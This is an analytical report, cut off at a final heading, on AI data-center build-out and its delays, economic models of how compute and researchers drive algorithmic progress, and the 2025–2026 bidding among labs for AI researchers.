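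Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports the 2025 figures for Colossus 2, which are estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The August figures come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, and the April figures from its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

Stargate's plans grew much faster than its working capacity. During 2025 the partners added five sites, raising planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts and planned investment to more than $400 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate*. In April 2026 the only site running was in Abilene, Texas, where construction began in the second quarter of 2024, well before the partners announced Stargate. In late November Epoch AI estimated Abilene's capacity at 1.02 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than it had projected for the finished campus, so all eight buildings were probably running. At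 Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, Abilene accounts for about $36 billion, or 7% of the $500 billion.

The rest of Stargate isn't necessarily late. Epoch AI expects five of the other six sites to reach full capacity at the end of 2028, around three years after construction began. Abilene took about two and a half years, but some of the newer sites are nearly twice its size. A cancellation by one company also needn't reduce total capacity. After OpenAI dropped an expansion that would have taken Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, Microsoft agreed to take the adjacent 900-megawatt site.

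Colossus 2 grew faster than almost any other site, but not as fast as its owner claimed. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, Elon Musk announced that the site had reached one gigawatt when satellite images showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts. It had passed one gigawatt of total power by August 2026, at most 17 months after xAI bought the warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found similar mismatches between announcements and visible activity at the original Colossus and at a data center in the United Arab Emirates.

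Epoch AI's forecasts are a better test of delay than company announcements, because companies have reasons to exaggerate. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five American sites would pass one gigawatt of total power.

| Site | Forecast date | Total power, late November 2026 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's New Carlisle campus, used by Anthropic | January 2026 | 1.35 GW |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1.6 GW |
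| Microsoft's campus near Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | 0.85 GW |
| Meta's Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.9 GW |
| Stargate's Abilene site | July 2026 | 1.1 GW |

Three of the five sites had reached one gigawatt by late November, though not necessarily on time. The Microsoft and Meta sites probably had not, which would make them at least eight and six months late, respectively. Meta's Prometheus might just have reached it, since cooling overhead varies between sites. On this evidence, delays of half a year or more are common even at the best-funded sites. But the overall build-out hasn't stalled. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

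### Late deliveries and cancelled turbines

Microsoft gave the clearest first-hand evidence of delays. In July 2026 it expected to spend $50 billion on capital projects in the following quarter, but it fell about $5 billion short because outside suppliers, which rent out working AI chips, delivered capacity late. Microsoft now expects some of their capacity in the first half of 2027. Amy Hood told analysts that demand still exceeded supply (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). She didn't give a reason for the delays, but Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* suggests that electricity shortages and local opposition may have caused them.

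The delay is small next to Microsoft's budget, taking about 10% off one quarter's spending and 3% off the forecast for the year. An earlier and larger cut, from $190 billion to $175 billion, was unrelated to construction. It happened because Microsoft had started to spread long data-center leases over 25 years instead of 15, which lowers the spending it reports, according to CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise* (2026). The same report lists $329.1 billion of data-center leases that Microsoft had signed but that had not yet begun, which gives a better idea of how far commitments run ahead of capacity.

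Some neoclouds are much further behind their plans. Parekh reports that Nscale, a British company, had about 25,000 advanced chips online in August 2026, against nearly 500,000 planned. Microsoft reportedly pulled out of Nscale's first British data center, in Essex, where the grid may not deliver power until the 2030s. Nscale says its relationship with Microsoft hasn't changed and it is considering other sites and sources of power.

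SoftBank ordered more power equipment than it needed. In November 2026 it reported a $3.7 billion loss on advance payments for equipment at its American data-center projects. The Standard's *SoftBank books US$7 billion quarterly loss on US data center hit* (2026) reports that its chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, said competition for such equipment had led the company to buy before settling its specifications. Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that SoftBank had reserved more than 13 gigawatts of gas turbines. It needed 9.2 gigawatts for a power plant in Ohio and cancelled the remaining reservations.

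Reservation fees alone don't explain the loss. Tom's Hardware puts them at tens of millions of dollars per gigawatt, so fees on all 13 gigawatts would total less than $1.3 billion. SoftBank must also have paid for equipment already on order, and it had to unwind some contracts. It can recover up to $2.1 billion through rebates on future purchases.

Observers disagree about why SoftBank changed course. Lee, in *SoftBank posts $7 bn loss as US data centre costs mount*, links the change to the victories of candidates opposed to data centers in the American midterm elections. But the loss came in a quarter that ended in September, more than a month before the vote. Peter Gardett, chief executive of Noreva, told TechCrunch that SoftBank had to reserve more turbines than it needed to get any of them sooner. If other buyers have done the same, the waiting lists overstate how many turbines buyers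 will use, and each cancellation shortens the wait for someone else. The cancelled orders are therefore poor evidence that data centers are running late. SoftBank still plans to start building the Ohio plant in early 2027.

### Ways round the wait

Developers who can't get a grid connection in time can generate their own electricity. At least three Stargate sites will have on-site gas plants, which Epoch AI expects to save time but raise costs. xAI placed mobile gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, reports that civil-rights and environmental groups sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI was running turbines without permits. The groups believed there were 33 turbines, the state regulator confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from May. xAI responded that its data centers "cannot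 currently function" without the turbines.

On-site gas therefore avoids the wait for a grid connection but brings other risks, including a court order to switch off. It also adds to the demand for turbines. Brent Nelson of the consultancy Ascend Analytics thinks most data centers would do better with a smaller grid connection and large batteries, which can cover the hours when demand peaks or the utility restricts supply.

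The quickest way to avoid the delay is to rent a cluster that a rival has already built. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's first Colossus, which gives it about 340 megawatts of IT power, and it also rents part of Colossus 2. Its stock-market prospectus puts the full price at about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's estimates imply that both sites together will have cost about $71 billion to build by early 2027. Anthropic will therefore pay roughly half the construction cost each year for part of the capacity, though the rent presumably covers electricity and upkeep too. A lab with waiting customers will pay that much to avoid a delay of a year or more. The rent could also help xAI to build more.

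### Ordering before the demand is visible

Epoch AI's article on lead times argues that these delays will slow the growth of compute even if investors stay enthusiastic. Because nobody knows how well a much larger investment will pay, companies prefer to expand in steps of perhaps tenfold and check the revenue from the resulting products before deciding on the next step. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, because larger projects involve slower stages such as building power plants and chip factories. Companies therefore wait longer at each step to see that revenue.

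The alternative is to order early, based on a guess about future demand. Suppose a company orders enough capacity for demand to triple each year, but demand only doubles. These rates are hypothetical, though OpenAI's revenue has roughly tripled each year.

| Lead time | Capacity to order, relative to today's demand | Share idle if demand only doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 18% |
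| 1 year | 3 times | 33% |
| 18 months | 5.2 times | 46% |
| 2 years | 9 times | 56% |
| 3 years | 27 times | 70% |

The same modest error about growth leaves a company with a sixth of its capacity idle after six months and more than two-thirds idle after three years.

Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company bought too little compute. It buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 its revenue grew 14-fold while its compute bill grew less than fourfold. It therefore ran short and paid a premium for short-term capacity.

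Anthropic has since made commitments much further ahead. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026, and it later signed about $245 billion more. Some of the capacity will arrive only between 2028 and 2031. This counts against Epoch AI's assumption that companies will wait for evidence of returns, although Anthropic has kept some flexibility. It can end its deal with xAI on 90 days' notice from early 2027, and it pays Nscale only for the capacity Nscale delivers.

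Epoch AI says its estimate could be too high, and that lead times may grow by only about four months for each tenfold increase. Colossus 2 supports the lower figure. It had cost about $36 billion by August 2026, and xAI had built it in about 17 months, while Epoch AI's table implies two to three years at that cost. Abilene cost about as much and took roughly as long as the table implies. Two sites are too few to show which figure is right, and neither required a new chip factory, the slowest stage on the list.

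Because of these delays, today's models reflect older decisions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. If most of its research took place in the second quarter, the lag Denain and Wu assume, then even the newest compute under Anthropic's long contracts was ordered between October 2024 and June 2025. The capacity Anthropic rented from xAI in May is an exception, since those chips were already running.

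Capital spending is recorded closer than an order to the time when compute starts working, because companies book much of it when equipment arrives or when they pay for it. But models come out some months after the research behind them, so the record budgets of 2026 have probably contributed only a little to the models released that year. If Anthropic's usual lead time holds, a long-term order placed in November 2026 will bring working compute between November 2027 and May 2028, and the first models to benefit will come out a few months later.

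## How much capability extra compute and extra researchers buy

A lab can use a running cluster to train a larger model or run experiments, and it can hire more people to design the experiments. Economists have a standard model of what research spending produces, and several groups have applied it to AI. The model narrows the disagreement to a few quantities, but it can't reliably estimate what another billion dollars would add, because outsiders know too little about what the labs put in.

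### Why steady progress needs growing inputs

The model goes back to a 1995 article by the economist Charles Jones. In the AI version, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when new methods reach the same capability with half the training compute. R is research input, a combination of researchers and the compute they use for experiments. Then

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ ÷ A^β

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If it were 1, twice the research input would bring progress twice as fast, but people who work at the same time often try the same things. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 as a conservative value, at which 100 times the research effort speeds up progress only about 30 times. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the rate of progress that the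 same research input can produce.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, 2020) found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors needed ever more research effort to keep progress steady, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes.

The need for growing inputs follows from the formula. If A grows at the same rate every year, then R^λ ÷ A^β must stay constant, so its top and bottom have to grow equally fast. That gives

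growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R

In the long run, halving the growth rate of research input therefore halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. These are logarithmic growth rates, so halving a threefold yearly gain leaves a yearly gain of about 1.7-fold. If research input stops growing, progress continues but keeps slowing. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and efficiency is tripling every year when a lab freezes its research budget. The next tripling would take 1.8 years, and the one after that 5.5 years.

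Researchers can estimate the return to research, λ ÷ β, without knowing either exponent, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated a return of 0.95 from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025, when its compute rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold.

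Both estimates depend on how fast algorithms improve, which is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If research input triples each year, a tenfold gain implies a return of 2.1, and the ends of the interval imply returns of 0.6 and 3.6. With a return of 3.6, permanently doubling research input would eventually make algorithms 12 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, compared with only 1.5 times for a return of 0.6.

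Ho and Whitfill also point out that OpenAI benefits from academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI has. If total research input grew more slowly than the company's own, the true return is higher than the estimated 0.95.

### Whether compute can stand in for researchers

A lab can spend new money on chips, people or both, and the result depends on how easily one replaces the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, so a lab short of chips can have its staff design experiments more carefully, and a lab short of staff can run more experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits how much the other can contribute.

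The table shows how much total research input rises in each case. It uses economists' usual formula for this and gives compute two-thirds of the weight, which is Ho and Whitfill's estimate of compute's share of research spending.

| Change | Substitutes (σ = 2) | In between (σ = 1) | Complements (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the compute, same researchers | 6.0 times | 4.6 times | 2.5 times |
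| 10 times the researchers, same compute | 3.0 times | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times both | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| Unlimited compute, same researchers | No ceiling | No ceiling | 3 times |
| Unlimited researchers, same compute | No ceiling | No ceiling | 1.5 times |

In the last column, spending more on only one input soon stops helping. Even mild complementarity limits how much one input can help. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates that at a σ of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would speed up algorithmic progress only about 30 times if compute stayed the same. His figure is consistent with equal weights on compute and labor. If compute had two-thirds of the weight, the limit would be about eight times.

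Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices labs have made. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and compute estimates for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one lab in one year. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the two are substitutes, labs should have moved their budgets towards compute. If they are complements, the share going to researchers should have risen, because labs would need people to make use of the cheap compute.

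Whitfill and Wu estimated that when researchers became 1% more expensive relative to compute, labs used about 2.6% more compute per researcher, which is an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58.

They then changed one assumption and got the opposite answer. A lab that trains larger models may also need larger experiments, because a result from a small model may not hold for a big one. So they counted the experiments a lab could run near the scale of its newest models, dividing its research compute by its training compute. Training runs grew so quickly that the cost of each of these experiments rose faster than wages. On this measure, labs spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, which is what firms do when inputs are complements. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but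 this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

| Data or method | σ, counting raw compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
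| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Neither column is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio from a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption gives every lab the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year, so the right-hand column could hardly have shown labs trading researchers for experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the column's estimate badly wrong. The one-third ratio is also doubtful, because an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts the compute for OpenAI's experiments in 2024 at about nine times that of its final training runs.

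The left-hand column has problems too. Calculating compute prices a different way lowers σ from above 1 to 0.89. The estimate also changes with the size of the training runs, which it shouldn't if raw compute is the right thing to count.

How much capability extra compute and extra researchers add depends heavily on whether lessons from small models carry over to large ones, as Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* If they do, a lab can test many ideas with little compute, and clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale, which suggests that labs need large experiments.

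A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's essay, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, makes a good case that compute and research labor are not strong complements. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labor by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, labs should by now have far more compute than their researchers can use, and hiring should bring enormous gains. This objection works against an economic model that counts raw compute, but it is weaker if experiments have to grow along with AI models, because then the number of useful experiments a lab can run has grown far more slowly than its compute.

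Work published in 2026 hasn't settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complements but leaves limits on experimental compute to later work. Cunningham and colleagues call the 2025 estimates inconclusive and propose that labs randomly vary how much staff and compute each team gets, then compare the results. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

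Labs have mostly increased compute and researchers together, so their record shows little about what would happen if one stopped growing. For now, the safest reading is that increasing both together works, but favoring one heavily might not.

### When compute buys the researchers

Labs can now turn compute into research labor by running AI models as researchers and programmers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Using models this way makes it easier to balance spending on labor and compute, since a lab that can't find enough people can buy more chips instead. But the models need experiments too, and running the models leaves fewer chips for those experiments.

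Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI's boost to research productivity would let progress accelerate without further growth in money, chips or people. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute goes with a gain of about 15 points. If the return to research is 1, progress becomes self-sustaining once each extra point makes research about 15% more productive.

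The paper roughly estimates the actual figure at 9% per point. This is based on reports from Anthropic's staff that they worked four times as fast with Claude. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was about zero. The paper describes the fourfold gain as very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

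The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9% figure. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%. Anthropic would then be above the threshold by its staff's account but below it by METR's. Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to keep rising, so self-sustaining progress could be close even if it hasn't started. Money would then mainly affect how soon a lab reached that stage.

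### What a one-off doubling of spending buys

Suppose that effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Fourfold comes from hardware, which is how fast OpenAI's computing power grew through 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, and threefold comes from algorithms. One lab then doubles its spending and keeps it at twice the level it would otherwise have had. It reaches each level of capability earlier by

ln 2 ÷ ln 12 = 0.28 years

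or a little over three months. The lead stays at three months however long the trend continues, because a single doubling shifts the curve without making it steeper. To gain a full year, the lab would have to spend 12 times as much, which fits Ord's complaint that progress is poor per dollar.

The calculation assumes that:

- the extra money buys compute at the old price, and the compute works at once;
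- capability depends only on effective compute;
- effective compute keeps growing twelvefold a year afterwards;
- the extra money doesn't help the lab find better methods.

The last assumption is the least realistic, because labs spend most of their research compute on experiments. The table relaxes it, using Ho and Whitfill's return of 0.95 and two-thirds weight for compute, and changes some of the other numbers.

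| Case | Time gained |
|---|---|
| As above | 3.3 months |
| Higher prices, so twice the money buys 1.5 times the compute | 2.0 months |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold | 2.3 months |
| Twice the compute for both training and experiments, same researchers | 5.5 months |
| Twice the compute and twice the researchers | 6.5 months |
| Effective compute grows only 3.5-fold a year | 6.7 months |

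The two cases with better methods show the eventual gain, which takes a year or more to arrive in full, and assume that σ is 1. If compute and researchers are complements instead, adding compute alone gains less than 5.5 months. The last row applies if the whole field slows down. An extra dollar then saves more time because the lab would have taken longer to reach the same point without it.

Fourfold hardware growth and threefold algorithmic growth may also be linked. Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At 10^15 FLOP the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result, and at 3 × 10^16 FLOP it needed 26 times less. Some of the apparent progress from new algorithms could therefore come from running a few good ones at larger scale. If so, a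 lab that doubled its compute would also use it more efficiently, and some of its algorithmic progress would stop if it stopped adding compute. The experiments were tiny by current standards, and the researchers extrapolated the results by about five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of recent models.

Three months of the trend equals about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at the rate Cunningham and colleagues use. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. So doubling the compute can matter more than a minor release, although customers might notice other improvements first.

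### From slower compute growth to slower progress

If spending stops growing as fast, the same reasoning works in reverse. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied it to METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. They assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments. Between 2019 and 2025, both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at steady rates. Putting these together, they derived

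growth of time horizon = constant × growth of research compute

so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

If staff numbers keep growing while compute slows, the estimated drop is about 45%. This calculation mistakenly gives researchers the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave to compute. Correcting the weights changes the drop to about 47%, so the mistake has little effect.

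One forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans as reported in September 2025, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. On that path, AI agents would reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach tasks of that length seven years later than if the trend continued. The delays are longer for longer tasks, because agents would have to make more of the progress after the slowdown. These dates are based on task length doubling every seven months, so the gap between them is more informative than the years themselves.

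Two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, also provide a test of part of the theory, because models within a family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of training compute. Across about four orders of magnitude, ten times the compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well, with some flattening at the top. If the flattening is real, the delays are much longer, and agents would reach one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

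The test supports the claim that compute lengthens the horizon when methods stay the same. It gives little evidence for the other half of the theory, that compute drives better methods, because any two series that grow steadily will look proportional, and staff, revenue and data spending were growing too. The forecast also assumes that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more compute. It fails if Cunningham and colleagues' threshold is reached soon.

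Even so, the proportional rule is useful for estimating how a change in spending would affect progress. If the leading labs' compute growth fell from fourfold to threefold a year, as it might once they ran out of other users' chips to take over, the doubling time of the horizon would lengthen from seven months to about nine. If spending stopped growing and compute grew only through better chips, at 1.7-fold a year, the doubling time would lengthen to about 19 months. OpenAI's plans for 2026 show no sign yet of a slowdown to threefold compute growth. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times its 2025 spending.

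### GPT-5 and the size of the final run

OpenAI's models before 2025 seemed to show that capability simply followed the size of the training run. If the runs had kept growing as before, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, as Transformer reports in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI thought it was worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5 followed in August and was clearly better at tasks such as programming and search. It probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

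Labs used to spend about 100 times more compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, than on post-training, the stage that follows. From late 2024, new methods for training models to reason made post-training far more productive, so a lab could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a run that once took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would take $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

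The cost of the final training run is a poor guide to a model's capability. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, although the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat smaller rivals.

Total research spending tracks capability better than the size of the final training run does. OpenAI's compute bill for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while its final run got smaller. The research model predicts this pattern when experiments produce the better methods. The pattern doesn't show that the extra $4 billion caused the improvement, because OpenAI might have found the reasoning methods on a smaller budget. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model within months using less training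 compute, though it may have learned partly from the outputs of other models.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply GPT-5's new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because that would have taken more experiments and post-training data than OpenAI had time to produce. Competitors were already ahead of it in programming. A bigger budget for the final training run would have helped little without more testing and data.

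Epoch AI predicted that the saving would be temporary. As with the reinforcement learning that Ord examined, expanding post-training would take much more compute once it used about as much as pre-training, and OpenAI would have to return to larger runs. OpenAI seems to have done so with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Brockman called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. That is more than Epoch AI's highest estimate for GPT-4.5, which was trained on an older and slower generation of chips. Astra very likely used more compute than GPT-4.5, though nobody outside OpenAI can be sure without knowing how long its run lasted.

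OpenAI already plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for future work. If a later run used all of them for as long as Astra used its 100,000, the extra compute alone would equal about seven months of the twelvefold trend.

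## Bidding for researchers, and whether it speeds the whole field

Labs have been bidding for researchers almost as hard as for chips, but the benefit to the field is less clear. Enough chip orders eventually lead a manufacturer to build another factory, whereas a lab that wants someone who has already trained a large model usually has to hire that person away from another lab.

### How fast the workforce is growing

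The most useful figures for 2026 come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks careers through public information, and are reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Zeki counted 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers, interns and sales staff. The number of people in these jobs grew by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind. Across the whole sector, growth was 23% a year since 2022. The article describes the sector figure as growth in hiring but compares it with the labs' headcounts, so it probably also measures growth in headcount.

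A researcher who moves from DeepMind to Anthropic adds to Anthropic's headcount but not to the sector's. Such moves are common. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. The 23% is therefore a better guide to the field than the growth of any one lab.

Total headcounts are easier to find but include many people who do no research. In late 2023, Anthropic had 300 employees and OpenAI had 770, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Anthropic had about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of its prospectus, so it grew about 2.7-fold a year. OpenAI plans to have 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would be growth of about 2.1-fold a year, but Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links the plan to a push to sell to businesses. Epoch AI also found sales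 jobs among the labs' open positions, some of them for government customers.

Counts of new doctorates and of authors at the main machine-learning conferences cover a wider pool. Many of these people never work on large models, and most lack the compute to try. The number of doctorates also responds slowly to pay. A student drawn into the field by 2025 salaries will probably graduate around 2030. Conference counts increasingly miss people at the frontier because labs now publish less. DeepMind, for example, introduced a six-month embargo on some generative-AI papers. So the number of authors could rise quickly while the number of people who advance the best models barely changes.

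Recruiters think that number is tiny. The head of AI recruiting at the agency Razoroo estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 people in the world can both develop and deploy a foundation model (a large, general-purpose model), according to *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다* in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026). That would be at most a tenth of Zeki's 20,900. A Chinese headhunter put the number who could lead large-scale pre-training in China at 200, according to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. Recruiters profit from scarcity, so these estimates are probably low. At the other extreme, Bain & Company, which counts AI skills of every kind, expects the United States to need more than 1.3 million AI workers in 2027 and to have fewer than 645,000.

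In the research model, staff growth of 23% a year adds much less to research input than growth at a single lab's pace. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, two-thirds of the weight on compute, and compute growing as fast as OpenAI's did, research input would grow 2.4-fold a year with no new staff. It would grow 2.6-fold if staff grew 23% a year, and 3.2-fold if staff grew 2.3-fold a year, as OpenAI's did. On these assumptions, the inflow of people adds only about 7% a year to the field's research input. If compute and researchers are complements, slow staff growth holds research back more and each extra researcher is worth more.

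### The contest of 2025

Mark Zuckerberg began contacting researchers himself in June 2025. The next month, he told investors that superintelligence research needed the smallest team that could keep the whole system in mind.

On June 12 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the training-data company Scale AI. The shares carry no votes, according to Fortune (2026), and Scale AI stayed independent, but its co-founder Alexandr Wang and some colleagues moved to Meta. On June 25 news came out that Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who set up OpenAI's Zurich office, were joining him. Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning model o1, also left for Meta, and four more departures were reported on June 28. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that he felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something, and that the company was revising its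 pay.

Meta launched its new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, on June 30. Wang led it, and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, ran products and applied research. In July Meta hired Ruoming Pang from Apple, where he led the 50 to 60 people who built the company's foundation models. Several of his colleagues followed. About a dozen leading AI researchers and engineers left Apple during the year, some for OpenAI, Cohere or xAI. Meta also lost more than a dozen researchers and engineers to xAI, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, while Elon Musk called Meta's offers "insane".

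Many of the sums in the press were offers or rumors.

| Amount | What it was for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| $14.3 billion | 49% of Scale AI | Completed purchase |
| $100 million signing bonuses | Meta's offers to some OpenAI staff | Sam Altman's claim, which Meta disputed |
| Over $200 million across several years | Meta's offer to Pang | Press reports |
| Up to $300 million over four years | Meta's largest packages | Press reports |
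| $1.5 million in shares for 2025 | Average for OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees | Company financial documents |

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the $100 million claim publicly. Beyer said he had received no such bonus. According to Huxiu's *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (2026), Meta spokesman Andy Stone described the figure as a total of different kinds of pay. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the offers were real and cheap compared with the value the companies created. All four accounts could be nearly right if a few people received very large packages with little cash up front.

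The OpenAI average is better supported because the Wall Street Journal took it from financial documents, according to Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*. It implies about $6 billion in share awards for the year, compared with a reported cloud bill of $16 billion. Share awards dilute the owners' stakes but use no cash, so they compete with chips for money less directly than salaries do.

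### The moves of 2026

Researchers kept changing employers in 2026, and Anthropic gained the most. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined in May. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold, followed in June, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues came after him. In the same week, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of its Gemini models, to OpenAI. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) cites an incomplete count of at least six chief technology officers who left private companies worth over $1 billion for Anthropic between late 2024 and mid-2026. The article's list of prominent recruits also includes economists, so counting famous names overstates what Anthropic added to model research.

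Other researchers left to start companies. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round. In August Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop. New companies lose people too. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year, and The Information reported days later that she was returning to OpenAI. Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on xAI's Grok models left after SpaceX bought the company in February, some through layoffs.

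Zeki's ratio of arrivals to departures roughly indicates which companies were winning the competition for talent. DeepMind hired 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Huxiu cites conflicting figures for Meta from People in AI, a talent database, which show that the company hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The two sources may cover different jobs and months, but a company can clearly hire heavily without growing much.

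Money explains only some of this. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that researchers also want compute, influence and freedom to follow their own approach. Some hurry because they expect AI to do more of their work, which would reduce their bargaining power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried internally about recruits who come for the money, according to Axios' source.

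### What the field gains when a researcher moves

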